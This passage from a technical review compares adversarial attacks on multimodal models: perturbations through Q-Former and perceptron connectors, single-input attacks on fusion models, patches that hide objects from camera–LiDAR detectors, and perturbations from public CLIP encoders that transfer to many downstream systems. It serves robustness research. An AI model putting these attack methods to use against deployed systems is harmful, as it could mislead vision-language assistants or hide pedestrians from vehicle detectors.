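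All of these surrogates had the same architecture, so sending the gradient through a Q-Former is not enough to strengthen an attack. The Q-Former must also have learned to pick out information that the victim's connector uses. This finding is in some tension with Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the weakness is inherent in the architecture, although they varied the surrogates' training but not the victims'.

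### Is the number of image tokens to blame?

A Q-Former passes 32 vectors to the language model, whereas LLaVA-1.5's perceptron passes 576. To test whether this explains the difference, Zhang and colleagues reduced the number of image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B by averaging neighbouring ones, first in 2-by-2 blocks and then in 4-by-4 blocks. With 144 tokens, the model scored 68.63 under the encoder attack and 69.19 under the connector attack. With 36 tokens, it scored 66.72 and 67.30.

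The attack through the connector never became the stronger of the two, even when LLaVA had almost as few image tokens as InstructBLIP. This is good evidence that having few tokens does not by itself create the extra weakness. It is weaker evidence about compression in general, because averaging gives every patch in a block the same fixed weight. A Q-Former instead uses learned attention to choose patches for each image, so a perturbation can change the choice.

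### What else differs between the two families

Zhang and colleagues recommend perceptrons for uses that require high security. Their comparison shows that an attack gains nothing by going through LLaVA's perceptron, but not that models with perceptrons are safer overall. Under the encoder attack in their study, LLaVA-1.5 lost 8 points and InstructBLIP lost 26, both with Vicuna-13B. Kim and colleagues tested models with the same two connectors and the same Vicuna-13B. Under their attack on middle-layer values, LLaVA-1.5 lost almost 80 points and InstructBLIP about 29. They used twice the budget and one perturbation for all images, so the sizes of the losses are not comparable between the studies, but the reversal shows that the ranking of the two families depends on the attack.

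The families differ in more than their connectors. InstructBLIP has a larger encoder, from a version of CLIP named EVA-CLIP, and takes smaller images. Its language model stayed frozen during multimodal training, while LLaVA's developers trained Vicuna further on image tokens, which may have made it more tolerant of distortion. Any of these differences could contribute to the 23-point gap in losses between the Vicuna-7B models under the encoder attack.

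They are less of a problem for the extra loss, because that figure compares two attacks on the same model, but they could still affect it. An attack on one encoder's output may leave more room for improvement than an attack on another's, regardless of the connector.

InstructBLIP's Q-Former takes both the image and the question as input, while LLaVA's perceptron takes only the image. The connector attack on InstructBLIP could therefore concentrate on whatever the question was about. The connector attack on LLaVA and the encoder attack on either model could not do this.

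### A stronger attack without a weaker part

The extra loss could arise even if the Q-Former never magnified a disturbance. Suppose an encoder outputs two numbers and the connector passes on only the second, unchanged. One perturbation changes the two numbers by 5 and 1, and another changes them by 2 and 4. An attack that maximizes the total squared change in the encoder's output would use the first perturbation, because its total is 26 and the other's is 20, but this changes the connector's output by only 1. An attack that maximizes the change in the connector's output would use the second perturbation and achieve a change of 4, which is four times as large, even though this connector cannot enlarge any change.

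InstructBLIP's encoder produces 257 vectors of 1,408 numbers, and the Q-Former reduces them to 32 vectors of 768, about a fifteenth as many numbers. An attack on the encoder's output may therefore use much of its perturbation budget to change information that the Q-Former would have discarded. A perceptron discards little because it converts each token separately into a longer vector. An attacker has little to gain from targeting the perceptron's output instead of the encoder's, and backpropagating through the extra layers may even make the search slightly worse.

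The averaging experiment counts against the simplest form of this explanation, because averaging 16 tokens into one also removes detail but did not make the connector attack the stronger one. Learned selection could behave differently if it keeps details that averaging would blur. Researchers could test this by measuring the Q-Former's gain under both attacks. If the gain is much higher for the perturbation computed through the connector, and the encoder's output has changed by less, then that perturbation is changing the output in directions the Q-Former is especially sensitive to. Comparing this gain with the gain for random changes of the same size would show whether the Q-Former magnifies disturbances in general or only a few well-chosen ones.

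### Does reading the question matter?

*QAVA* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025), another paper by much the same team, makes the influence of the question easier to examine. The team attacked the Q-Former's output without knowing which question a user would ask. They drew questions at random from VQA v2, unrelated to the image, and maximised the change in the Q-Former's output for those questions. They tested the attack on 32 images with 50 questions each, again with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

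InstructBLIP with Vicuna-7B scored 78.00 on clean images. The attack reduced its score to 44.41 using the 50 real questions, 45.70 using one random question, and 44.07 using 25 random questions. Knowing the real questions made almost no difference, so the extra loss in the connector study is unlikely to come mainly from tailoring the perturbation to each question.

The attack also damaged the model's performance on a different task. When Zhang and colleagues asked the same model for short captions of images they had attacked using ten random questions, its score on CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions, fell from 160.5 to 16.9. An attack that maximised the error in the language model's answers to ten random questions lowered the score only to 71.4. Errors that persist across wordings and tasks are one sign of a systematic error, but the study did not examine whether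 the wrong answers resembled one another.

Zhang and colleagues compared attacking the Q-Former's output with attacking through the entire model, using random questions for both. In four InstructBLIP models, the Q-Former attack lowered the score by 10 to 15 points more than the whole-model attack. Results were less consistent in four BLIP-2 models, whose Q-Former does not read the question. The Q-Former attack was stronger by 15.4 and 2.2 points in two models and weaker by 2.9 and 4.2 points in the other two.

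Reading the question may therefore explain part of the advantage in InstructBLIP. An attack through the entire model may adapt too closely to the questions it was computed for. When the attack was given the real questions for InstructBLIP with Vicuna-7B, it reduced the score to 42.41, slightly lower than the Q-Former attack did. However, this comparison does not include an encoder attack, so it cannot show whether BLIP-2's Q-Former adds to the encoder's weakness. Running the encoder and connector attacks on BLIP-2 would answer that directly.

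### Targeted attacks through a Q-Former

Cao and colleagues, a different team, provide evidence from a harder task, in which the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. They used 200 steps and a budget of 8/255 to compute perturbations through a Q-Former that had completed only the first stage of training and was not yet attached to a language model. They then applied the perturbations to five complete models. Each attack used the same type of encoder as the model it targeted.

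In one experiment, the attack combined the Q-Former's training objectives with an ordinary encoder objective to try to make the model describe the image with an unrelated caption. In the other, the attack used only the Q-Former objectives to try to change the answer to one question. The table shows how many percentage points the attack gained over the most successful of five methods that did not use a Q-Former.

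| Victim | Connector | Gain, false caption | Gain, false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | Q-Former | 12.9 | 1.3 |
| InstructBLIP | Q-Former | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Q-Former | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| LLaVA | Linear layer | 2.4 | 5.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Linear layer | 6.2 | 2.4 |

In the captioning results, the attack's gains were mostly larger against models that have a Q-Former, which could suggest that Q-Formers are a weakness. But the attack also gained against LLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT, which have no Q-Former. There, the surrogate's Q-Former must have helped by giving the attack a better objective, perhaps because its training taught it more about how images relate to text. The attack would have the same benefit against the other three models, and its larger gains there might mean only that the surrogate resembled their connectors.

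The pattern does not hold in the question-answering results, where LLaVA's gain was larger than BLIP-2's or MiniGPT-4's. If Q-Formers had a large weakness of their own, an attack that relied entirely on a Q-Former should have exposed it here too. The attack's success rate before the gain was already 81.7 per cent on BLIP-2, which left less room for improvement, but it was only 64.7 per cent on MiniGPT-4. The study also changed both the objective and the module at once, so its results do not isolate the effect of either.

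### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A single set of matched models could test most of these explanations. Researchers would train four connectors between the same frozen encoder and frozen language model, using the same data: a perceptron, a perceptron with averaged tokens, a Q-Former that sees only the image, and a Q-Former that also reads the question. They would attack each model at the outputs of the encoder and the connector, strengthening both attacks until the scores stopped falling.

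If the connector attack did more harm only with the Q-Former that reads the question, the likely cause would be access to text. If it did more harm with both Q-Formers, that would point to learned compression. If it did so with neither, the difference that Zhang and colleagues found probably came from the encoders or the training of the original models. The encoder attack should include a version aimed at the values in the encoder's middle layers, because an attack on the encoder's output can miss most of the damage possible there. If the connector attack beats only the output version, that is not evidence of a new weakness.

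Such an experiment would still treat the Q-Former as one piece, although its self-attention layers started from BERT's weights and its cross-attention layers from random ones. To learn whether the Q-Former inherited extra weakness from BERT, researchers would have to restore the clean output of each kind of layer in turn, and also train another Q-Former whose self-attention layers started from random weights. If that version were just as fragile, the extra weakness could not have come from BERT.

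## Testing whether fusion protects a model or exposes it

An encoder or connector passes a disturbance along a single path. A fusion layer also receives a second input, which could limit the damage if the attacker hasn't altered it. For example, a car's laser scanner may still detect a pedestrian after an attack on the camera image has hidden them.

One argument against fusion is that it lets an attacker choose which input to perturb. If the model relies mostly on one input, perturbing that one may be enough for the attack to succeed. Adding an input can also expose a model to attacks that couldn't affect the model it was built from. For example, a language model that takes only text can't be attacked through images until it is given an image input.

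### The margin argument

Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, worked out when each side is right for a simple design in which two encoders produce vectors and a linear classifier reads them side by side. The correct answer's lead over its closest rival is then a sum:

lead = c₁ζ₁ + c₂ζ₂ + β

The margin ζ measures how clearly one modality's vector favours the correct answer over the rival. The fusion weight c determines how much that margin counts, and β is a constant unaffected by perturbations. The Lipschitz constant τ bounds how fast each margin can change with its own input.

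To change the answer through the first modality alone, an attacker has to remove the whole lead, and each unit of perturbation removes at most c₁τ₁. No perturbation shorter than

r₁ = (c₁ζ₁ + c₂ζ₂ + β) / (c₁τ₁)

can succeed. If the attacker perturbs both inputs, the denominator becomes √((c₁τ₁)² + (c₂τ₂)²).

As an invented example, suppose an image and a text each have a margin of 1, the fusion weights are 0.8 for the image and 0.2 for the text, the Lipschitz constants are 10 and 2, and β is zero. The fused model's lead is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, so its guaranteed radius is 1/(0.8 × 10) = 0.125 against image attacks and 1/(0.2 × 2) = 2.5 against text attacks. A single-modality parent has only its own margin, and its fusion weight cancels out, so its guaranteed radius is its margin divided by its Lipschitz constant, ζ/τ.

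| Attack on | Fused model | Image parent | Text parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.125 | 0.1 | No effect |
| Text | 2.5 | No effect | 0.5 |

The fused model is slightly safer against image attacks than its image parent, and five times as safe against text attacks as its text parent. However, a small change to an image may now defeat it, while images had no effect on the text parent. Whether fusion protects a model therefore depends on which parent it is compared with and whether the attacker can alter images or text.

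With β at zero, the formula splits into two parts:

r₁ = ζ₁/τ₁ + c₂ζ₂/(c₁τ₁)

The first part is the image parent's own radius. The second is what the text adds, which is only 0.025 here because the model gives the text little weight. If the text is misleading and its margin is −1, the lead drops to 0.6 and the radius to 0.075, below the image parent's 0.1.

The comparison also assumes that each encoder keeps the margin it had in its parent. Yang and colleagues argue that training often breaks this assumption. Once the model can predict the answers well enough from one modality, it learns little from the other, so the other's margin stays small while the weight on the first modality grows. They call this modality preference. It is most dangerous when the preferred modality also has the larger Lipschitz constant, as in the example, where the product cτ is 8 for the image and 0.4 for the text.

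As with any Lipschitz guarantee, a small radius does not prove fragility, and image radii cannot be compared with text radii.

### Models that watch and listen

Yang and colleagues tested the argument on Kinetics-Sounds, a set of ten-second video clips of actions that a person could recognise by sight or by sound. Their model did not use attention. It had two small convolutional encoders, one for three still frames and one for the soundtrack. They used PGD to perturb one input, with a perturbation length of up to 1.0.

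| Condition | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Both inputs clean | 64.3 |
| Video perturbed | 61.6 |
| Sound perturbed | 11.0 |
| Video missing | 48.0 |
| Sound missing | 23.0 |

The model depended more on sound than on video, and perturbing the sound did far more harm than perturbing the video. It also did more harm than removing the sound. Merely destroying the information in the soundtrack would have left accuracy near 23 per cent, so the attack must have supplied false evidence that the clean frames could not outweigh.

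A version of the experiment with food photographs and text used a vision transformer and BERT as encoders. The text mattered more here. Accuracy was 82.2 per cent with both inputs, 78.3 per cent without the image and 5.0 per cent without the text. An attack on the image reduced accuracy only to 72.8 per cent, so the text did protect the model. But accuracy was higher with no image than with an attacked one, so a user who suspected an attack would have done better to discard the image.

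*On Adversarial Robustness of Large-scale Audio Visual Learning* also used clips from Kinetics-Sounds but found the opposite pattern. Its fused model scored 86.5 per cent on clean clips, 85.6 per cent with the sound perturbed and 6.6 per cent with the video perturbed. Its video branch combined a convolutional network with a transformer and analysed motion over time, which may have made the video a better guide than three still frames. The perturbation budgets also differed (the length here was at most 0.1), and perturbations of the same length may not be equally severe for sound and video. Still, the results suggest that which input is weaker depends on the model and its training as well as on the data.

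The same study comes closest to comparing a fused model with its parent. It attacked an audio-only model and a fused model with the same budget and number of steps, using AudioSet, a dataset of about two million clips with labels for 527 kinds of sound. The scores are mean average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Perturbed input | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Audio only | None | 0.383 |
| Audio only | Sound | 0.183 |
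| Fused | None | 0.427 |
| Fused | Sound | 0.310 |
| Fused | Video | 0.339 |
| Fused | Sound and video | 0.182 |

With only the sound perturbed, the fused model kept 73 per cent of its clean score, while the audio-only model kept 48 per cent. This protection disappeared when the attacker perturbed both inputs. The study's conclusion that multimodal models are not necessarily more robust holds for that stronger attacker, but the fused model did better when one input stayed clean. The comparison is incomplete without a video-only model. The result also does not test attention as a method of fusion, because the branches contain attention layers but the fusion step only places their outputs side by side.

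### One perturbed input against two clean ones

Two clean inputs should be able to compensate for a perturbed one. Yang and colleagues tested this in their 2022 study of single-source attacks, using models that take three inputs. The tasks were to name the action in a kitchen video from its frames, motion and sound; to detect road users from a camera image and two depth maps; and to judge from sound, video and words whether a speaker liked a film. The attacker perturbed one input at a time, using ten steps of PGD, and for text could replace one word per sentence.

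The table shows accuracy for verbs and sentiment and average precision for cars, all in per cent. The fused model in the first two columns places the three feature vectors side by side. The third column gives the score of a separate model that never receives the perturbed input, and the last column gives the score under attack after the team redesigned and retrained the fusion step.

| Task and perturbed input | Fused, no attack | Fused, attacked | Two clean inputs | New fusion, attacked |
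|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbs: frames | 59.0 | 0.1 | 55.8 | 48.0 |
| Verbs: motion | 59.0 | 0.2 | 50.0 | 48.5 |
| Verbs: sound | 59.0 | 0.1 | 53.9 | 46.5 |
| Cars: camera | 93.5 | 14.3 | 90.4 | 85.1 |
| Cars: laser depth | 93.5 | 1.6 | 93.2 | 87.8 |
| Cars: stereo depth | 93.5 | 3.6 | 92.8 | 89.8 |
| Sentiment: sound | 79.8 | 56.9 | 78.6 | 73.2 |
| Sentiment: video | 79.8 | 51.2 | 73.4 | 69.9 |
| Sentiment: text | 79.8 | 39.5 | 69.8 | 66.1 |

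In most rows, the clean inputs held enough information for a nearly normal score, but the ordinary fused model did not use it. Perturbing one of the three inputs reduced accuracy on verbs almost to zero.

Averaging the scores of three single-input models did no better, with verb accuracy of 0.4 per cent or less under every attack. An average is a vote in which nobody limits the size of a ballot. If two clean inputs each put the right verb 4 points ahead and the perturbed input puts a wrong verb 20 points ahead, the average favours the wrong verb by 4. (These numbers are invented.)

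Much of the weakness was already present before fusion, so an attacker who has the pre-trained feature extractor has most of what an attack needs. The team trained a classifier on a single input, using the same extractor as the fused model, and computed the attack on that classifier. When they applied the perturbation to the fused model, verb accuracy fell to between 0.5 and 1.5 per cent, although the attacker knew nothing about the fusion step or the other two inputs.

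The fusion step was also vulnerable on its own. When the team bypassed the extractors and perturbed the extracted features directly, verb accuracy fell to 0.3 per cent or less. This attack could change the features by up to 3, but without knowing their typical size, we cannot calculate a gain or tell whether 3 is a small change.

The new fusion step contains a small network that compares the three feature vectors and estimates which, if any, is inconsistent with the others. These estimates set the weights of four fusion operations, one that uses all three inputs and three that each leave out a different one. The extractors stayed fixed during training on perturbed inputs, so for the road scenes the team adjusted only about 3 per cent of the model's weights. Against attacks computed with full knowledge of the new fusion step, the scores recovered to within 20 points of those of the models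 with two clean inputs, and mostly much closer.

Fusion can therefore protect a model even when an attacker has completely fooled its extractor, if the fusion layer checks the inputs against one another. A control with random estimates supports this explanation for verbs, where accuracy under attack was zero, and for cars. It is less convincing for sentiment, where the random version scored 74.5 per cent under the sound attack, slightly more than the real one. The attack also ran for only ten steps, and a longer one might get around the check.

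The main results don't include a single-input model under the same attack, but the scores are so close to zero that such a model could hardly do much worse. These failures also occurred without any attention in the fusion steps.

### Camera-only attacks on camera–LiDAR detectors

LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances, gives self-driving cars a three-dimensional picture of their surroundings. Detectors that combine it with cameras usually rely more on the LiDAR, so attacking the camera alone severely tests the idea that attackers should target the input a model relies on most. *Fusion Is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) tested this attack on six such detectors and one camera-only detector, using road scenes from a public dataset and leaving the LiDAR data unaltered.

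They simulated two kinds of adversarial patch, placing one on the road to hide any nearby object and the other on a single object to hide only that object. The table gives mean average precision over all objects for the road patch and the detector's confidence in the target for the object patch. Both measures run from 0 to 1.

| Detector | How it combines the inputs | Road patch: before, after | Object patch: before, after |
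|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | Cross-attention | 0.758, 0.759 | 0.655, 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | Cross-attention | 0.807, 0.808 | 0.658, 0.110 |
| UVTR | Aligned 3D grid | 0.850, 0.862 | 0.894, 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | Camera features added to LiDAR input | 0.724, 0.716 | 0.734, 0.177 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | Aligned overhead map | 0.886, 0.553 | 0.714, 0.219 |
| BEVFusion-PKU | Aligned overhead map | 0.824, 0.353 | 0.712, 0.168 |
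| BEVFormer | Camera only | 0.519, 0.514 | 0.955, 0.095 |

The road patch hurt only the two BEVFusion detectors, which project camera and LiDAR features onto a common overhead map and then join them. Both detectors with cross-attention were unaffected, but cross-attention was not necessary for resisting the patch, since UVTR and PointAugmenting also resisted it and combine their inputs in other ways. The camera-only detector, BEVFormer, resisted it too, so the two BEVFusion models were more vulnerable to this patch than a model with no second sensor, although they were not built from BEVFormer.

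The object patch cut the confidence of every detector, by 69 to 89 per cent for the fused detectors and by 90 per cent for BEVFormer. Clean LiDAR data thus gave only limited protection, even though LiDAR supplies most of the information about shape and distance. Among the fused detectors, the two that use cross-attention lost the largest shares of their confidence. Six models that differ in many other ways are too few to establish a pattern, but the results do not support a general claim that cross-attention protects a model.

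TransFusion and DeepInteraction did well against the road patch, but Cheng and colleagues designed that attack to lower detection scores directly, with no objective aimed at the attention weights. Lovisotto's experiments on DETR showed that this kind of attack can miss much of a model's vulnerability. The two models might therefore not ignore a road patch designed to draw their queries.

As in the invented example, whether fusion protects or exposes a detector depends on what it is compared with. A LiDAR-only detector would be immune to all of these patches, so adding a camera exposes it to attack, while adding LiDAR gives a camera-only detector some protection. Cheng and colleagues compare the detectors by fusion method, not by the origin of their weights, so the experiment cannot show whether inherited layers are more vulnerable than new ones.

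### When one input changes how the model reads the other

The simple margin argument assumes that a perturbed image affects only the image's margin. Cross-attention breaks that assumption, because a change in the image can alter what the layer does with the text. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues extend their 2024 bound to cover this. For an attack on the image alone, it becomes

r₁ = (c₁ζ₁ + c₂ζ₂ + β) / (c₁τ₁₁ + c₂τ₂₁)

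where τ₁₁ limits the image's effect on its own margin and τ₂₁ limits its effect on the text's margin. In the earlier example, τ₁₁ is 10. If τ₂₁ is 5, the radius shrinks from 0.125 to 0.111. At 10 it equals the image parent's 0.1, and at 20 it is 0.083. A fusion layer can therefore lose all the protection it gained from the text if a changed image disturbs the text's contribution strongly enough. The bound does not say how large τ₂₁ is in a real model.

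ALBEF allows a more direct test because it has separate encoders followed by a fusion encoder with cross-attention. In a 2022 study, Zhang and colleagues computed attacks on the outputs of the separate encoders and of the fusion encoder, both for ALBEF and for TCL, which has the same layout. The attacker had an image budget of 2/255 and ten steps, and could replace one word of the text. The table gives success rates in per cent for visual entailment and for retrieval (choosing the right caption for a photograph).

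| Model and task | Perturbed | Attack before fusion | Attack through fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF, retrieval | Image | 59.2 | 60.0 |
| ALBEF, retrieval | Both | 66.4 | 65.7 |
| ALBEF, entailment | Image | 31.8 | 42.3 |
| ALBEF, entailment | Both | 39.5 | 52.7 |
| TCL, entailment | Both | 36.6 | 49.9 |

Attacking through the cross-attention layers made no real difference for retrieval but added 10 to 13 points for entailment. If those layers had a general weakness, it should have appeared in both tasks. Zhang and colleagues have a simpler explanation. For retrieval, both models use the separate encoders' outputs to shortlist captions, but they judge entailment from the fusion encoder's output alone. An attack on the fusion encoder's output therefore affects the answer more directly in entailment than in retrieval. A 2025 study found a similar advantage for attacks through Q-Formers,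 which also contain cross-attention, but this may not show a general weakness in cross-attention either.

CLIP has no fusion layers, so it can be compared with ALBEF, which does. When both models used the same image encoder design, an attack on the vector for the whole image succeeded 56.2 per cent of the time against CLIP and 48.7 per cent against ALBEF on one set of photographs. On another set, it succeeded 41.3 per cent of the time against CLIP and 48.6 per cent against ALBEF. Zhang and colleagues concluded that having a fusion encoder made no clear difference to robustness. However, the models also differed in training data and objectives, which could hide a real effect in either direction.

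Perturbing both inputs can be less effective than perturbing one. On ALBEF's entailment task, attacking the image alone succeeded 77.3 per cent of the time, while combining separate attacks on the image and the text succeeded 70.6 per cent of the time. (These rates are higher than those in the table because the attacks targeted the final answer.) The two perturbations can push the fused vector in conflicting directions. If each moves it by one unit, the combined shift is 1.73 units when the angle between them is 60 degrees, but only one unit when the angle is 120 degrees.

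Co-Attack, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, avoids such conflicts by changing the text first and then computing the image perturbation with the changed text in place. It raised the success rate on entailment to 79.3 per cent, just 2 points more than the image attack alone. In retrieval, it helped more against CLIP than against ALBEF:

| Model | Photographs | Separate attacks | Co-Attack |
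|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | Flickr30K | 65.7 | 70.6 |
| ALBEF | COCO | 60.5 | 58.8 |
| CLIP | Flickr30K | 64.0 | 73.8 |
| CLIP | COCO | 46.3 | 51.0 |

An attacker can therefore coordinate changes to images and text even when a model has no cross-attention. CLIP's answer depends on how similar the two encoders' vectors are, so pushing them apart is enough. A successful attack on both inputs is thus weaker evidence of a flaw in the fusion layers, because the same kind of attack works on a model without them.

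Zhang and colleagues also tested visual grounding, in which ALBEF finds the part of a picture that a phrase describes. ALBEF ranks candidate regions with a map derived from its attention, so an attack succeeds only if it disturbs the map. The best attacks succeeded 14 to 22 per cent of the time, far less often than in entailment. The attention map may be harder to disturb than the model's answers, at least when an attack does not target the map.

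### Does it matter where the inputs meet?

Late fusion keeps the inputs apart until the final scores or the last few layers, while early fusion mixes them from the start. Late fusion limits how far a disturbance can spread, but early fusion gives the clean input more opportunities to correct the perturbed one.

Neither prediction holds consistently. In the experiments with three inputs, joining the features before the final layers and averaging the final scores failed almost equally. Among the camera–LiDAR detectors, the road patch barely affected PointAugmenting, which adds camera features to the LiDAR data at the beginning, but badly degraded both BEVFusion detectors, which join their features later.

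The 2024 study by Yang and colleagues has a more controlled comparison on Kinetics-Sounds. When PGD perturbed both inputs, their late-fusion model scored 26.8 per cent, and a version whose convolutional branches exchanged information midway scored 32.1 per cent. The second model also had higher clean accuracy, at 66.9 per cent compared with 64.3, so part of the difference may come from a better model overall. It still depended on sound, and its accuracy without the soundtrack was 20.3 per cent, lower than the late-fusion model's 23.0.

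They also trained a transformer from scratch on VGGSound, a larger set of clips, using attention to mix sound and video throughout. Accuracy was 43.1 per cent with the video perturbed and 22.8 per cent with the sound perturbed. Modality preference evidently occurs with attention as well as with simple fusion steps.

A multimodal transformer that started from weights trained on ImageNet reached 67.9 per cent on clean Kinetics-Sounds clips but only 8.7 per cent under PGD on both inputs, far below the convolutional late-fusion model. This comparison doesn't show whether the inherited attention layers caused the gap, because the two models also differ in architecture and there is no transformer trained from scratch on the same clips to compare against.

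### Training with the vulnerable modality in mind

If modality preference is the problem, training could correct it. Yang and colleagues use a two-step procedure. They first add a penalty that enlarges the smaller of the two margins, so the neglected encoder has to learn more. They then hold both encoders fixed and adjust the fusion weights to increase the guaranteed radius, which shifts weight away from a modality that is easy to disturb.

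On Kinetics-Sounds, the procedure worked as the theory predicts. Accuracy without the soundtrack rose from 23.0 to 59.1 per cent, so the model had learned much more from the video. Accuracy also rose from 11.0 to 32.7 per cent with the sound perturbed, and from 64.3 to 75.8 per cent on clean inputs. Sound was still a much weaker point than video, since the model scored 68.2 per cent when the video was perturbed instead.

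The results on other data are less encouraging. The table shows accuracy in per cent when PGD perturbed both inputs by a length of up to 0.5. UCF101 consists of action videos, and its two modalities are frames and motion.

| Training | Kinetics-Sounds | UCF101 | VGGSound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.8 | 43.1 | 5.6 |
| With the two steps | 46.8 | 43.3 | 12.4 |
| Adversarial training | 50.7 | 59.8 | 40.9 |
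| Adversarial training with the two steps | 60.2 | 60.2 | 41.4 |

Adversarial training alone beat the two-step procedure on all three datasets. Combining the two brought a large improvement on Kinetics-Sounds, but half a point or less on the other two datasets. Preference for a fragile modality seems to be one of several causes of weakness, and its importance varies with the data.

Balancing the modalities without regard to robustness can make a model more vulnerable to attack. Yang and colleagues tried three earlier methods that encourage a model to learn from both inputs. All three helped at least slightly on Kinetics-Sounds, but on UCF101 they reduced accuracy under attack from 43.1 per cent to between 20.5 and 37.7 per cent. Clean accuracy did not fall, so checking it alone would not have revealed the problem.

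The procedure is also harder to apply to attention. In the transformer trained on VGGSound, both inputs influence every token, which violates the theory's original assumptions, so Yang and colleagues used only the first step. Accuracy rose from 22.8 to 23.7 per cent with the sound perturbed and fell from 43.1 to 42.8 per cent with the video perturbed. The transformer with ImageNet weights gained more, from 8.7 to 20.8 per cent with both inputs perturbed. That is a considerable improvement, but the model still misclassified about four clips in five.

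## Checking how far an encoder's weakness spreads to systems built on it

Retraining a fusion step, as Yang and colleagues did, helps only the model with the retrained step. The encoder is often public and used in many other systems. In every system where developers leave it frozen, a perturbation computed on the public copy distorts the image vectors in the same way.

Reuse can therefore turn one model's weakness into a systematic error. For example, an operator might run three systems that each misread 10 per cent of images and accept the majority answer. If their errors are independent, at least two of the three are wrong on only 2.8 per cent of images (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028). If every error comes from the same distorted vectors and takes the same form, the majority is wrong on 10 per cent, which is no better than a single system. A universal perturbation like those of Kim and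 colleagues could cause such errors on most images rather than just one.

Real systems fall between these two cases. Many use another version of the encoder or train it further, and two systems may respond differently even to identical vectors.

### Perturbations from public CLIP encoders

Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024) gave the first broad demonstration that an encoder's weakness spreads to systems built on it in *As Firm As Their Foundations*. They computed perturbations on two public CLIP image encoders, a transformer (ViT-B/16) and a convolutional network (ConvNeXt-L), with a budget of 8/255 and 250 steps. The attack turned the vector for each part of the image away from its original direction in all the encoder's main layers. It used no labels and no information about the systems being attacked.

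They then gave the perturbed images to more than 20 models covering four tasks: segmentation (labelling every pixel), object detection, captioning and question answering. The table shows some of the scores. Segmentation scores measure the overlap between predicted and true regions, and caption scores use CIDEr, which can exceed 100.

| System and task | Its encoder | No attack | Perturbation from ViT-B | Perturbation from ConvNeXt-L |
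|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAN, segmentation | ViT-B | 54.1 | 6.1 | 30.8 |
| SAN, segmentation | ViT-L | 57.7 | 14.4 | 26.2 |
| ZSSeg, segmentation | ViT-B | 46.9 | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| FC-CLIP, segmentation | ConvNeXt-L | 57.0 | 24.8 | 0.9 |
| Detic, detection | ViT-B | 51.1 | 20.1 | 15.4 |
| CapDec, captions | ResNet | 92.4 | 40.6 | 29.7 |
| LLaVA, captions | ViT-L | 106.9 | 57.0 | 84.7 |
| LLaVA, questions | ViT-L | 54.1 | 37.6 | 50.2 |

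The perturbation from ViT-B cut LLaVA's caption score by almost half, even though LLaVA uses neither of the attacked encoders. Performance on question answering fell less, and Hu and colleagues suggest this is because models can guess some answers from the wording of the question.

An attack on the shared encoder transferred better than an attack on one complete system. A perturbation computed through all of SAN reduced SAN's score to 7.1 but left CAT-Seg, another segmentation model with a ViT-B encoder, at 38.8. The perturbation computed from the public encoder reduced SAN to 6.1 and CAT-Seg to 6.6.

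The detectors' results also suggest that the weakness came from CLIP. Under the most effective attack, the detectors kept an average of 29 per cent of their normal score for kinds of object seen in training, but only 14 per cent for new kinds, where they depend more on what CLIP learned.

Hu and colleagues also report that the models' mistakes often had the same meaning. In their example, most of the models identified a person in a scene that contained none. Such agreement would make the errors fully systematic, but the paper supports it only with this example and doesn't count how often the models agreed.

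### A convolutional encoder as a control

ConvNeXt has no attention layers, but perturbations crafted against it still reduced SAN's score from 54.1 to 30.8, even though SAN's encoder is a transformer. FC-CLIP, which has a ConvNeXt encoder, fell to 0.9. An encoder without attention can therefore have a severe weakness and pass it on to other systems, so a successful attack through an inherited encoder does not show that attention is at fault. Showing that would require a matched encoder without attention that passed on less of the weakness.

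The control does not rule out a contribution from attention. SAN with the larger ViT-L encoder shares no weights with either attacked encoder, yet the perturbation from the transformer harmed it more than the one from ConvNeXt. Similar attention layers could explain this, but so could similar training data. ZSSeg also has a transformer encoder, but the perturbation from ConvNeXt harmed it slightly more. The comparison also leaves out any attention in the later parts of these systems.

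Hu and colleagues also varied the training, repeating the attack on encoders that shared CLIP's architecture but had learned to classify images instead of matching them with text. Perturbations made on these encoders transferred much less, so the architecture alone, with or without attention, cannot explain why the weakness spreads.

They found that attacking all layers worked better than attacking only the last layer or one in the middle. Kim and colleagues found the opposite when they attacked the values in LLaVA's encoder. The two attacks had different targets, and Kim and colleagues knew the victim model's exact weights. An attack that must work on other encoders may do better if it does not depend on the peculiarities of a few layers.

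Hu and colleagues chose victim models that build on CLIP, so their experiments cannot separate inherited weaknesses from the general tendency of perturbations to transfer between networks. Separating the two would require a comparison with victims that use unrelated encoders.

### Identical, related and different encoders

*VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attacked ViT-L/14, the CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5. The attack turned the encoder's final image vectors away from their original direction, without using the question or the language model. With a budget of 4/255, it reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's caption score from 115.5 to 7.1 and its VQAv2 score from 74.5 to 38.4.

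This is far more damage than Zhang and colleagues' encoder attack did in the connector study, which left the same model at 69.30 with twice the budget. The objective explains part of the difference, because the VQAv2 score fell only to 53.6 when Mei and colleagues maximised the ordinary distance between the vectors instead of the angle. Mei and colleagues also used 100 steps, compared with 20 for Zhang and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues' encoder attack was therefore probably well short of the worst case, and its comparison with the connector attack would be worth repeating with the stronger objective.

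Mei and colleagues then tested transfer between encoders. TeCoA and FARE are adversarially trained versions of CLIP's ViT-L/14. The table gives caption scores, with a budget of 8/255 for the three LLaVA models and 16/255 for the others.

| Encoder attacked | LLaVA with CLIP | LLaVA with TeCoA | LLaVA with FARE | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 88.3 | 102.4 | 96.7 | 132.3 | 138.5 |
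| CLIP | 5.2 | 92.3 | 103.4 | 53.3 | 126.3 | 131.4 |
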